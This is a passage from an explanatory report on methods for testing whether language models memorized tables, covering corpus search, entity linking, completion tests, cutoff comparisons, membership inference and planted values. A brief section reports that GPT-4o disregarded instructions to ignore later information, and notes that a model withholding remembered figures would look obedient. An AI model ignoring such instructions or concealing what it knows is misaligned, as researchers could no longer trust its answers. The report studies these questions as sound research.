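Even a match within one sentence can be accidental. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a share price that rose by $35 to close at $510, where only the second number is the price. They also warn about mistaking a narrower quantity for the intended one, such as the literacy rate of rural India for that of India as a whole. Their rule-based program accepted a number only if a keyword such as "population" linked it to the country, the unit was right, and no narrowing adjective or word indicating change (such as "increase") came between them. A tester could apply the same checks to rebounds or revenue.

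### Counting mentions of an entity

Testers also want to know how often the training text mentions the player at all, because models tend to recall more about entities that appear often in their training data. The simplest method is to count an exact string, such as the player's full name. This misses mentions that use only a nickname or surname, and it includes other people with the same name.

Searching for a list of aliases recovers some of the missing mentions. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of each country under its different names in OLMo 2's pretraining text and found 441 million for China and 6.8 million for Luxembourg. They also counted how many mentions the model had been trained on by each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Larger countries tended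 to have more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned of two countries will therefore often pick the larger one without recalling either area.

Aliases bring in false matches too, since "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team. *Entity linking* deals with this by using the context to decide which entity a name refers to. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, applied it to the whole of English Wikipedia. They marked about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities, giving each entity its identifier from Wikidata, a public database. The marks come from three sources:

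- Hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors added. These are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
- An entity-linking program, which identifies further mentions by name.
- A coreference program, which works out what phrases such as "he" or "the team" refer to.

In the article on the quarterback Josh Allen, for instance, LMEnt assigns one "Buffalo" to the Buffalo Bills and another to the city, and it counts "the team" as a mention of the Bills. A string search for "Buffalo Bills" would find neither the short name nor "the team".

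Gottesman and colleagues compared LMEnt with string searches on 1,000 entities, using an AI judge to decide whether each passage was about the entity. LMEnt found more correct passages for 66–80% of the entities, depending on which string search it was compared with. At least 97% of the passages it returned were correct, even when it returned many. This figure fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases. Adding aliases made string search worse overall because it added more false matches than true ones. Dropping the coreference marks made little difference, though this may be partly because the judge saw only the passage and often couldn't tell whom "he" referred to.

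A string count can be too low for a player whom articles mostly call by surname, and too high for one with a common name. If the errors differ between players, a comparison of a star with a reserve will also be inaccurate.

A passage can mention the player without stating the fact, so LMEnt can also count the passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. On a set of questions about Wikipedia entities, this joint count tracked the accuracy of LMEnt's own models better than the count for the subject or the answer alone, or the number of page views. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right had a larger share of passages that gave both names explicitly, which suggests that models learn less from a pronoun like "he" than from a name.

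The joint count doesn't cover statistics such as rebound totals, because LMEnt marks only entities. A tester can instead retrieve every passage that mentions the player, including those that only say "he", and search them for 143 and the word "rebounds". This would find "He finished with 143 rebounds" even in a paragraph that doesn't repeat the player's name.

LMEnt also includes 12 models of up to one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Gottesman and colleagues trained them on the marked Wikipedia text and nothing else, so the counts give exact exposure only for these models. For OLMo or Pythia, the counts are at best a guide, although the same programs could mark other collections, using entity linking in place of the missing hyperlinks.

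### What a search can and cannot prove

A genuine match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model's answer came from it. The model may have failed to store the figure and then reached it by estimation or luck. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that the documents OLMoTrace returns should not be treated as causes of the output or as citations for it.

*Fact tracing*, which *TRAK* (2023) defines as identifying the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, is a separate and harder task. The benchmark it uses trains a model further on a set of article abstracts and keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly after this training but not before. A tracing method then has to pick out the abstracts that express those facts, but these may not be the abstracts that taught the model the facts. According to Liu and colleagues, methods that estimate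 the influence of each training example also require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

LMEnt's models allow a more direct check, because the suite records the training step that introduced each passage and includes a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. If a model gives the wrong rebound total at the last checkpoint before the step containing the player's statistics and the right one at the next checkpoint, recall becomes a much better explanation than estimation. The ideal test would be to retrain the same model without that passage, but few people can afford to do this with a large model.

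Searching the training data for a model's wrong answers is also useful. If a model gives the company's revenue as $43.1 million and a page in the training data contains the same error, the model probably learned the error from the data. If no document links that figure to the company, the model is more likely to have confabulated it.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the training data may contain the fact in a form that the tester didn't think of. A game report may spell the number out, an article may give it in another language, or a table may list 61 offensive and 82 defensive rebounds without the total. This is more common than an error in the search itself, which is rare. The tool that Barmina and colleagues built found the exact text of all 360 passages they had taken from the training data.

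The figure may also be in data from a later stage of training. OLMo 2 32B Instruct was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion in a middle stage and 1.6 billion in *post-training*, which turns the model into an assistant. Post-training data is only 0.03% of the total, but it can matter. When OLMo solved a competition problem by working out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, OLMoTrace found the same working in the post-training data, which a search of the pretraining text alone could have missed.

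If a cell doesn't appear in any form in the data from any training stage, the tester can treat it as probably unseen. A group of such cells makes a good control because the model's accuracy on them estimates the chance rate. Unlike cells from after the knowledge cutoff, they can come from the same seasons or years as the cells under test.

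## Testing whether a closed model has seen a table

Outsiders can't search the text on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their leading models. To find out whether one of these *closed models* has seen a table, a tester has to use its answers and sometimes the probabilities it assigned to them. Tables suit this better than ordinary prose because people usually share them as files with a fixed order of rows and columns, full of numbers that nobody could predict. A model that continues such a file correctly to the last digit has almost certainly trained on a copy of it.

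### Four tests of memory for a file

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) presents four tests based on this idea. All four use the table's CSV file, a text file with one line per row and commas between the values.

1. In the *header test*, the tester supplies the first few rows, breaks off partway through one, and has the model write what follows. The tester tries breaks in rows 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps the best result. The model passes if it completes at least the next row exactly. A pass shows memory of the opening rows only.
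2. The *row completion test* starts with a block of consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and the model has to write the next row exactly. This controls for the fame of the opening rows.
3. In the *feature completion test*, the model sees a complete row except for one value that is unique or nearly so, such as a person's name or a measurement with many decimal places. The rest of the row gives little help in working out such a value, so this controls for estimation. It also doesn't require the model to remember which row comes next.
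4. The *first token test* uses the same prompts as row completion but scores only the first token of the next row. It can detect partial memory, but lucky guesses are common, so it needs a baseline. If the rows are in random order, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common first token. Otherwise, it is the accuracy of a conventional statistical model that predicts the token from the preceding rows.

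These tests give the model part of the table in the prompt, so they are not closed-book, but the missing part still has to come from the model's weights. The prompts also include solved examples, which Bordt and colleagues took from other tables to avoid revealing anything about the one under test.

They ran the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models of 2023. These are the results for completing whole rows and for supplying one distinctive value:

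| Table | Rows, GPT-3.5 | Rows, GPT-4 | Distinctive value, GPT-3.5 | Distinctive value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | no suitable column | no suitable column |
| Titanic (passengers) | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Diabetes (medical records) | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult (census records) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
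| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |

GPT-4 had plainly memorized Iris and could write out the whole file from its first few rows. GPT-3.5's 35 completed rows are harder to interpret because many of the 150 flowers have nearly identical measurements, so a model can complete some rows by luck. Bordt and colleagues classed this result as ambiguous.

On the diabetes table, GPT-4 supplied 97% of the missing values but completed only 32% of the rows. A whole row is harder to get right because it contains nine values. The feature test also gives the model the other eight, which may help it recall the record. Similarly, listing a reserve player's points and assists in a prompt might help the model recall a rebound total that it wouldn't recall from a plain question. But the extra figures also make the total easier to estimate.

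Adult is the most useful table for separating recall from estimation. It contains over 32,000 census records in random order, and one column gives each record's statistical weight, a number that is nearly unique and almost unrelated to the other columns. Both models passed the header test on Adult, but neither completed any random rows or gave any correct weights. Their first tokens were right 24% and 27% of the time, against a baseline of 26%. GPT-4's wrong answers for the weight included 234721 and 209642, which are the weights in the fourth and eighth rows of the file.

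In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) suggest that models know the openings of files best because programmers often print the first few rows of a table to check that it has loaded, then publish the notebook that contains them. If so, testers should avoid the top rows of sports tables too. Alphabetical lists of NBA players begin with Alaa Abdelnaby, a reserve of the early 1990s, whose statistics may be much easier for a model to recall than those of other reserves.

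California Housing has 20,640 rows, each describing a small district. The earlier paper gave GPT-3.5 only the names of the table and its columns, and had it write sample rows. Of the individual values it wrote, 99.5% occur in the real file, but only 0.1% of the rows do. The model had combined real values into districts that do not exist, while keeping the correlations between columns roughly right. The 99.5% probably exaggerates how much the model had memorized, since most plausible latitudes and building ages will occur somewhere in a file of that size. In a table of basketball statistics, a made-up row for a reserve player could consist entirely of totals that other players really recorded. A figure is therefore evidence of recall only if it matches the value in the right cell, not if it merely occurs somewhere in the table.

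### Newer models and more sensitive tests

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026), a paper about synthetic data, repeated the tests on a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and found the same pattern on Adult. The model reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly, but it completed none of 25 random rows, gave none of 25 weights correctly, and did no better than chance on first tokens. Zero successes in 25 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11% (at 95% confidence), compared with about 1% for the 250 attempts in the older study.

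Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the four tests on six open-weight models, most of them small. None completed a row of Adult. On Iris, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 rows, and a Llama model with 8 billion completed 5. But they also report that the Qwen model got no first tokens right on Iris. A row can't be correct if its first token is wrong, so at least one test must have been scored wrongly.

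Silvestri and colleagues think exact reproduction is too demanding a test, so they propose multiple-choice questions. In one version, they hide about a fifth of a row's columns and offer five sets of values, one of them real. In the other, the model picks the real row out of five. They favor rows with rare combinations of values, which are harder to guess. They also repeat the questions on altered copies of the table, for example with anonymous column names, or with each column drawn independently, which breaks the links between values in a row.

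This method flagged all six models in Silvestri and colleagues' final comparison as contaminated with Adult and Titanic, five with a table of credit-card defaults, and four with Iris. It flagged none for a synthetic table that the researchers had made themselves, which is reassuring. But they count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, which is right 20% of the time. This threshold is low, because a model that has learned how age, marriage and work usually go together can reject some false options without having seen Adult. Anonymous column names would take away that advantage too, so a drop in accuracy on the altered copy doesn't prove that the model has seen the table. The researchers also compare the models with guessers that use the table's statistics, and treat beating those as stronger evidence.

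*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) removes every example of one category, such as one of the three iris species, from the prompt. The model then has to label the removed rows. A model learning only from the examples should almost never give the missing label, but the tested model recovered the original labels for Iris and for a breast cancer table almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the model learned about these datasets in training. It doesn't show memory of individual rows, because a model that has learned which iris species has tiny petals could label every flower of that species.

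Small changes to a table can also reveal whether a model has memorized it. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 details of Titanic passengers and had it predict who survived. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. When they replaced the names and identifiers and altered the numbers by about 1%, which barely affects how predictable survival is, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 82%. The same kind of change made no significant difference on tables that appeared after its training. A similar test could compare a real player's line of statistics with a slightly altered one, although a drop in accuracy would show only that the model had recognized something in the line.

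### Comparing answers before and after the cutoff

If a table keeps growing, the tester can compare the model's accuracy on entries from before and after its knowledge cutoff, as Kotawala did with stock-market returns. Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran a larger study of this kind on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023. They asked for the closing level of the S&P 500 on every trading day from 1990 to February 2025, first with only the date and then with the closing levels of the two previous days. They also checked whether each answer correctly showed a rise or fall from the previous day's close.

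| Information in the prompt | Measure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | Average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Date only | Correct direction | 81% | 46% |
| Date and two previous closes | Average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Date and two previous closes | Correct direction | 81% | 54% |

When the prompt gave only the date, the error rose almost 28-fold. Much of that increase reflects market growth, as the index climbed from about 4,300 to about 5,950 over the 17 months after the cutoff and nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were too low. A model that always answered with the last level in its training data would have made errors of about this size.

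The average error before the cutoff doesn't prove that GPT-4o had stored each day's close. Someone who remembered only the close at the end of each week, and drew straight lines between those points, would miss by roughly 0.6% and get the direction right about 74% of the time. (This assumes independent daily moves averaging about 0.75%.)

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also ran the test with instructions to ignore later information, but GPT-4o seems to have disregarded those instructions. Its average error was 1.39% for the 1990s and 0.67% for 2000–2008, but only 0.05% for 2009–2015 and 0.03% for 2016–2023. For the last two periods, it got the direction right 97–98% of the time. These later results are hard to explain without recall of individual days, whereas the model could have estimated the older answers from a few remembered levels.

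Giving the model the two previous closes almost removed the difference in error before and after the cutoff. Repeating the last close gives an error of about this size, so an accurate answer was no longer evidence of recall. Getting the direction of the move right was still evidence, because it is hard to predict from the previous closes. Accuracy on direction fell from 81% before the cutoff to 54% after it, which is about what always answering "up" would get.

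Nearly exact answers can still suggest that a model has seen the data, even when the prompt includes recent prices. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the previous 20 days of the Nasdaq index and had it predict the next day's value. Its average error was 0.07% in 2020, before the training cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's value in 2022 would have given a slightly smaller error of 1.20%.

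A more volatile series avoids much of this difficulty. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the number of jobs US employers added each month, as first published. Its average error rounded to 0.00% for the nine years before the cutoff and was 97% after it. One month's figure is a poor guide to the next month's, so recall is by far the best explanation for the earlier accuracy.

### Why outputs can't reveal forecasting skill

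Economists often want to know how well a model would have predicted a figure before it was published. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can learn this from a model that was already trained on the outcome. In simplified notation, their argument is as follows.

Let θ be the weights of the finished model, and θₜ the weights the same training would have produced using only text available at date t. For a question Q about an event after t, the economist wants the answer f(θₜ, Q) but can only observe f(θ, Q, P), where P is an instruction such as "use only information from before 2010".

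1. Suppose that the model correctly answers that the economy grew by more than 2.5% in a quarter of 2012.
2. One possibility is that the instruction worked. The model with weights θₜ would have given the same answer, and the forecast shows skill.
3. Another is that the instruction failed and the model recalled the outcome. The model with weights θₜ might have given a different answer.
4. Both possibilities produce the same observed answer. Trying more instructions doesn't help, because every answer comes from θ and both explanations can account for any set of answers.
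5. The observed answers therefore leave every possible value of f(θₜ, Q) open. In statistical language, the forecast is *not identified*.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model's weights contain the outcome either. It could be a genuine forecast that failed, or the model could have the information and be imitating a forecaster of the time. For the same reason, training a model to "forget" later events doesn't solve the problem unless someone can verify that the information is gone from the weights. The training may only have stopped the model from stating it.

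In an experiment on economic growth, researchers used GPT-4o's system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, to tell the model to use nothing after 2010. The instruction didn't work: the model's average error was 0.11 percentage points for 1990–2010 and only 0.05 points for 2011–2023. When the researchers repeated the restriction in the question itself, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its error on the other 13 rose to 0.59 points. That looks more like obedience, but a model that remembered the figures and withheld them would respond the same way.

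The argument applies when the tester has only the model's outputs and makes no further assumptions. It doesn't apply to a model trained only on text from before 2010, or to forecasts of events after the training cutoff. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts in *ChatMacro*, using ChatGPT to predict US inflation in real time. The predictions were largely inaccurate and out of date, although ChatGPT's forecasts for past dates, made under instructions to ignore later information, had been about as good as those from standard methods.

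Detecting recall alone is easier, since exact answers about unpredictable cells are still strong evidence of it. Failure to produce a figure is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, because a different prompt might elicit it. In ordinary conversation, GPT-4 responded that it did not know the column names of FICO, a credit dataset. When Bordt, Nori and Caruana first showed it column lists from other datasets, it gave the names correctly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of memory as a lower bound on what a model has memorized.

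A tester can also miss recall by checking answers against a different version of the data from the one the model memorized. GPT-4o's average error on month-end share prices was 0.37% for Meta but 36% for Apple, and its answers for Apple were mostly too low. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute the difference to Apple's longer price history, but share splits may explain part of it. Apple has split its shares several times and Meta never has, and many websites lower old prices to adjust for later splits. If GPT-4o recalled an adjusted price and the researchers checked it against the original, they would have counted a correct memory as a large error.

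Small samples from after the cutoff can mislead as well. GPT-4o got the direction of economic growth right in 97% of quarters before the cutoff and 100% afterwards, but the second figure covers only six quarters. With 17 monthly observations, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so a large difference from the period before the cutoff could go undetected. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that researchers should make data from after the cutoff their main test if they have enough of it, but shouldn't be reassured by a handful of months.

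### The order of the rows

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the fact that models learn the order of a file along with its contents. If the rows of a table are in random order, a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If it does, it was probably trained on the file.

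To carry out the test, the tester adds up the logarithms of the model's token probabilities for the file in its published order, then does the same for many shuffled copies. If r of m shuffled copies score at least as high as the original, then

p = (r + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled copies scores as high as the original, p is 1%, so a model that had never seen the file would produce such a result only 1% of the time. Oren and colleagues could detect files of 1,000 examples that appeared only a few times in the training text, even with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They then checked five publicly available models and found little evidence of widespread test-set contamination.

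Adult would be a suitable table because its rows are in random order. Most sports and census tables would not work because they are sorted alphabetically or from the highest total to the lowest, and a model will assign a higher probability to a sorted list than to a shuffled one even if it has never seen the list. The tester would need a file whose order is arbitrary but the same in every copy. Even then, a positive result would show only that the file was in the training data, and the model might still be unable to recall the reserve's rebounds.

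### Guessing membership from probabilities

*Membership inference* means judging from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method measures the probability the model assigns to the text, assuming that text from the training data gets higher probabilities. Researchers usually score these methods by the chance that a text from the training data ranks above one from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

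Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models trained on the Pile, where it is known which texts were in the training data. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. The paper gives two main reasons. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text and use most of it only a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. Unseen documents also often share long passages with seen ones, which makes the two hard to separate. This overlap must be severe for statistics, since two websites' tables for the same season may differ only in layout.

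Some earlier methods seemed to work well because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods, so the methods could succeed by telling old text from new. Comparing basketball tables from 2019 with tables from 2026 would have the same flaw, because the later tables contain new names.

Stronger methods use *reference models*. The tester trains many similar models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models of up to a billion parameters. It showed that membership inference can work on language models, but in practical settings the attacks had an AUC below 0.7. That is too low to establish whether a model saw a particular row, and hardly anyone could afford to train reference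 models comparable to a leading closed model.

A negative result means little unless the same method works on known cases. Nnona's 2026 study includes such a check, although it tests synthetic tables, not a language model, for traces of private records. It ran four attacks on the synthetic tables and then on files that do contain rows from the original data. The attacks detected those rows, though only weakly for a table of about 36,000 records. Someone testing a closed model could try a method on the Iris dataset first, but success there wouldn't prove that the method can detect an obscure table, because Iris appears so often on the web.

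False positives are an even harder problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that measuring the false positive rate would require the same model trained without the text, which the tester doesn't have. They recommend verbatim reproduction or planted random data as proof.

### Planted values

Publishers planted false entries in reference works long before language models existed. A Kansas telephone company put four fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers. All four turned up in a rival's directory, and the dispute between the two companies reached the US Supreme Court in 1991.

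A publisher of basketball statistics could do something similar by changing 20 obscure totals before releasing a table. If the publisher picks each false total at random from 50 plausible wrong values, a model that hasn't seen the table has at most a 2% chance of matching any given false total, however good its estimates are. The expected number of matches is then at most 0.4, and the chance of three or more is at most about 0.7%. Three matches would be good evidence that the model had trained on the table or a copy of it and was recalling the false values the publisher had planted.

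If the tester can see token probabilities, a planted value can leave a detectable trace even when the model doesn't state it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted sentences containing random numbers into training text. They then ranked the inserted number among all the possible ones by the probability that the model gave it. Their score is

log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value).

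A nine-digit number that ranks first among a billion possibilities scores about 30. A number the model hasn't learned will have a random rank, so its score will usually be close to zero.

However, a single planted cell is unlikely to leave a detectable trace. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. Longer sentences repeated many more times gave a membership score of 0.75. Larger models memorize more, but a false rebound total that appears once in one table would probably still be undetectable.

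A false entry also has to be planted before the model is trained, and it makes the table less reliable for everyone else. A fictitious player does less harm than a false total for a real one, but official statistical agencies can hardly publish either. Testers can sometimes use an accidental error instead, such as the figure of $43.1 million for the small company's 1997 revenue, if it appears on only one website. But swapping two digits is a common mistake, so matching that figure is weaker evidence that the model saw the table than matching a random value.

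### Requirements and errors of each method

Many commercial services return only text, which rules out row-order tests and most membership inference. The other methods work with ordinary questions, although planting values also requires the publisher's cooperation.

| Method | What the tester needs | How it can wrongly indicate a seen table | How it can miss a seen table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header test | The file in its usual order | Opening rows are easy to predict, or the model learned them from a notebook and never saw the full file | The model saw a different layout or order |
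| Row completion | The file in its usual order | Duplicate or nearly identical rows | The model knows the values but not which row comes next |
| Feature completion | A nearly unique column | Other columns give the value away | The model stored only part of the row, or the prompt fails to bring the value out |
| First token | The file and a fair baseline | The baseline is too weak | The model memorized too few rows to raise the average |
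| Multiple choice | Convincing false options | General knowledge rules out some options | Rows are too alike to tell apart |
| Cutoff comparison | A known cutoff and enough later data | The later period is harder to predict | Recent values in the prompt make estimates as close as recall |
| Row order | Token probabilities and an arbitrary row order | The rows follow a pattern, such as the alphabet | The model saw the rows in another order, or too few times |
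| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and reference models for the strongest attacks | Seen and unseen texts differ in date or style | One document left too little trace |
| Planted values | Control of the table before training | Few possible values, or a copy of the table spread the error | Too few repetitions, or the developer filtered out the page |

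## How entity frequency predicts accuracy

A language model trained on a table of statistics will recall some cells and not others. The best-known predictor of which cells it recalls is *entity frequency*, the number of times the training text mentions the person, place or company a cell describes. It differs from the number of *exposures*, which counts only the passages that state the fact itself. The two usually rise together for a poet's birthplace, but often don't for statistics. A basketball star may be mentioned a thousand times as often as a reserve, even if both players' rebound totals appear in the same copies of the same table.

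### Early results on trivia questions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched five open text collections for the facts behind trivia questions. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

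Accuracy rose steadily with this count. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The count overstates how often the model was exposed to the fact itself. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents probably provide three or four exposures to the fact.

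People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and so did models given the right paragraph in the prompt. The models' trouble with rare facts therefore came from failing to remember them rather than from the questions being harder.

They also tested whether the documents cause the accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web text. They then took 100 questions from each frequency group, deleted every document that mentioned both entities (about 30% of the collection), and retrained the model from scratch. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, because both models did badly on them.

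The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Comparing the two models on questions whose documents remained in the training data would have measured this effect, but the paper reports only the questions with deleted documents. The drop on well-documented questions is probably too large for the shorter training to explain. The experiment provides almost no evidence about facts with only a few documents, which include most obscure statistics, because neither model could answer questions about them.

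Kandpal and colleagues projected that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, although their introduction puts the figure at 10¹⁵. Models have improved much faster than this projection implied. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall about 60% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages.

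Facts that are rare in one of the five collections are usually rare in the others. The rank correlations between the collections' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A tester who can't search a closed model's training data can therefore use an open collection to get a reasonable ranking of facts by frequency.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, which anyone can look up, instead of counting its mentions. They generated 14,000 questions of 16 types from Wikidata and asked ten models to answer them. Popularity correlated with correct answers at about 0.4 for OpenAI's davinci-003 but only about 0.1 for a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

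Larger models improved mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, a model of 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one of 20 billion got 16%, and davinci-003 got 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Accuracy was high on questions about a subject's country and did not correlate with popularity, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models used clues in the names. The correlation was strongest for questions that are hard to guess, such as who directed a film. Statistics that are hard to guess should behave more like the film questions than the country questions.

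### A formula for model size and topic frequency

In May 2026, Smith and colleagues published a formula that combines size and frequency. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", which has 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32.

A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the published record. A matching field raised the score and a contradicted one lowered it, so a reference that was right except for the year scored 0.70. Multiplying this by a rating of relevance gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The main formula comes from 16 models in four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

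quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

S is the number of works on the topic, and P is the number of parameters. P must be in billions, because with these coefficients a raw count would give an 8-billion-parameter model a score of almost exactly 1 on every topic.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, with 1,222,665 works, the three terms are 1.34, 2.80 and −5.19. They add up to −1.05, and σ(−1.05) is 0.26. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

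| Model size | Climate change (1,222,665 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Dividing a topic's number of works by ten lowers the sum by 0.46, and halving the model's number of parameters lowers it by about the same amount. A model with 405 billion parameters should reach a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 800 works, while one with 70 billion would need about 220,000 works.

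The formula explains 60% of the variation between the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the remainder comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, the formula predicts an average of about 0.17 across the 24 topics for a model with 8 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Smith and colleagues report that size explains 74–94% of the variation within a model family, but each of those fits uses only three to six models.

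They divide the curve into three regimes:

- On the *floor*, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.
- On the *ramp*, quality rises with size and frequency, and models often name a real paper but get some details wrong. The share of references that SourceVerify fully confirmed was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, 63% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 72% for the 405-billion-parameter one.
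- At the *ceiling*, further gains are small. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.76–0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85.

Rare topics remain difficult even for models that score well on common ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the sizes of the models used in the fit.

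The number of published works is an indirect measure of frequency, because nobody outside the developers has counted these topics in most of the models' training data. A topic with a million works also has many papers, some of them very famous, and each model chose which ten to list, so it could choose the ones it remembered best. A model asked for a reserve player's rebounds has no such choice, so the formula's scores are probably too high for single facts of the same rarity.

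The citation counts are better evidence about individual facts. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. If citations reflect how often the training text mentions a paper, larger models are recalling rarer papers, as the formula implies.

Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked its accuracy without his ratings. SourceVerify's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time, and it never classified a fake reference as real, so it is unlikely to have inflated the scores. The reference data for the open models are public.

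The bigger obstacle to using the formula here is that Smith and colleagues state that they have not tested it on numerical quantities. A partly correct reference can still score 0.70, but a rebound total of 134 instead of 143 is wrong. When they scored only whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper, the coefficient for model size rose from 1.48 to 2.08, while the coefficient for topic frequency rose only from 0.46 to 0.52. Scoring exact figures as right or wrong might also show a steeper effect of model size.

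### Why the share of facts seen once limits accuracy

A model can't recall a fact that its training text never stated, and the facts that appear exactly once, called *singletons*, provide an estimate of how many are missing. This is the basis of the lower bound on errors in Kalai and colleagues, which extends a result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. With birthdays as the example, the argument has three steps:

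1. Suppose the training text contains N independent statements of people's birthdays, and person i's birthday makes up a share pᵢ of all such statements. The expected share of the N statements that are singletons is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance that one more statement would give a birthday the text has not yet mentioned is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Each pᵢ is tiny, so these sums are almost equal. If 20% of the statements are singletons, about 20% of new statements would concern missing birthdays. Alan Turing devised this estimate.
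2. A model that put all its probability on birthdays from its training text would be overconfident, because those make up only 80% of new statements. A calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for others.
3. The model has no way to tell which of the remaining statements are true. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to wrong dates.

The unavoidable errors therefore concern facts that the training text never stated. The model may have stored the singletons perfectly. The bound doesn't apply if a tester asks only about cells that definitely appear in the text.

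The exact version also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of singletons, E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% if the text contains a million birthday statements and 18.0% if it contains 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than about s, so the bound can't be much higher.

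The proof needs several assumptions:

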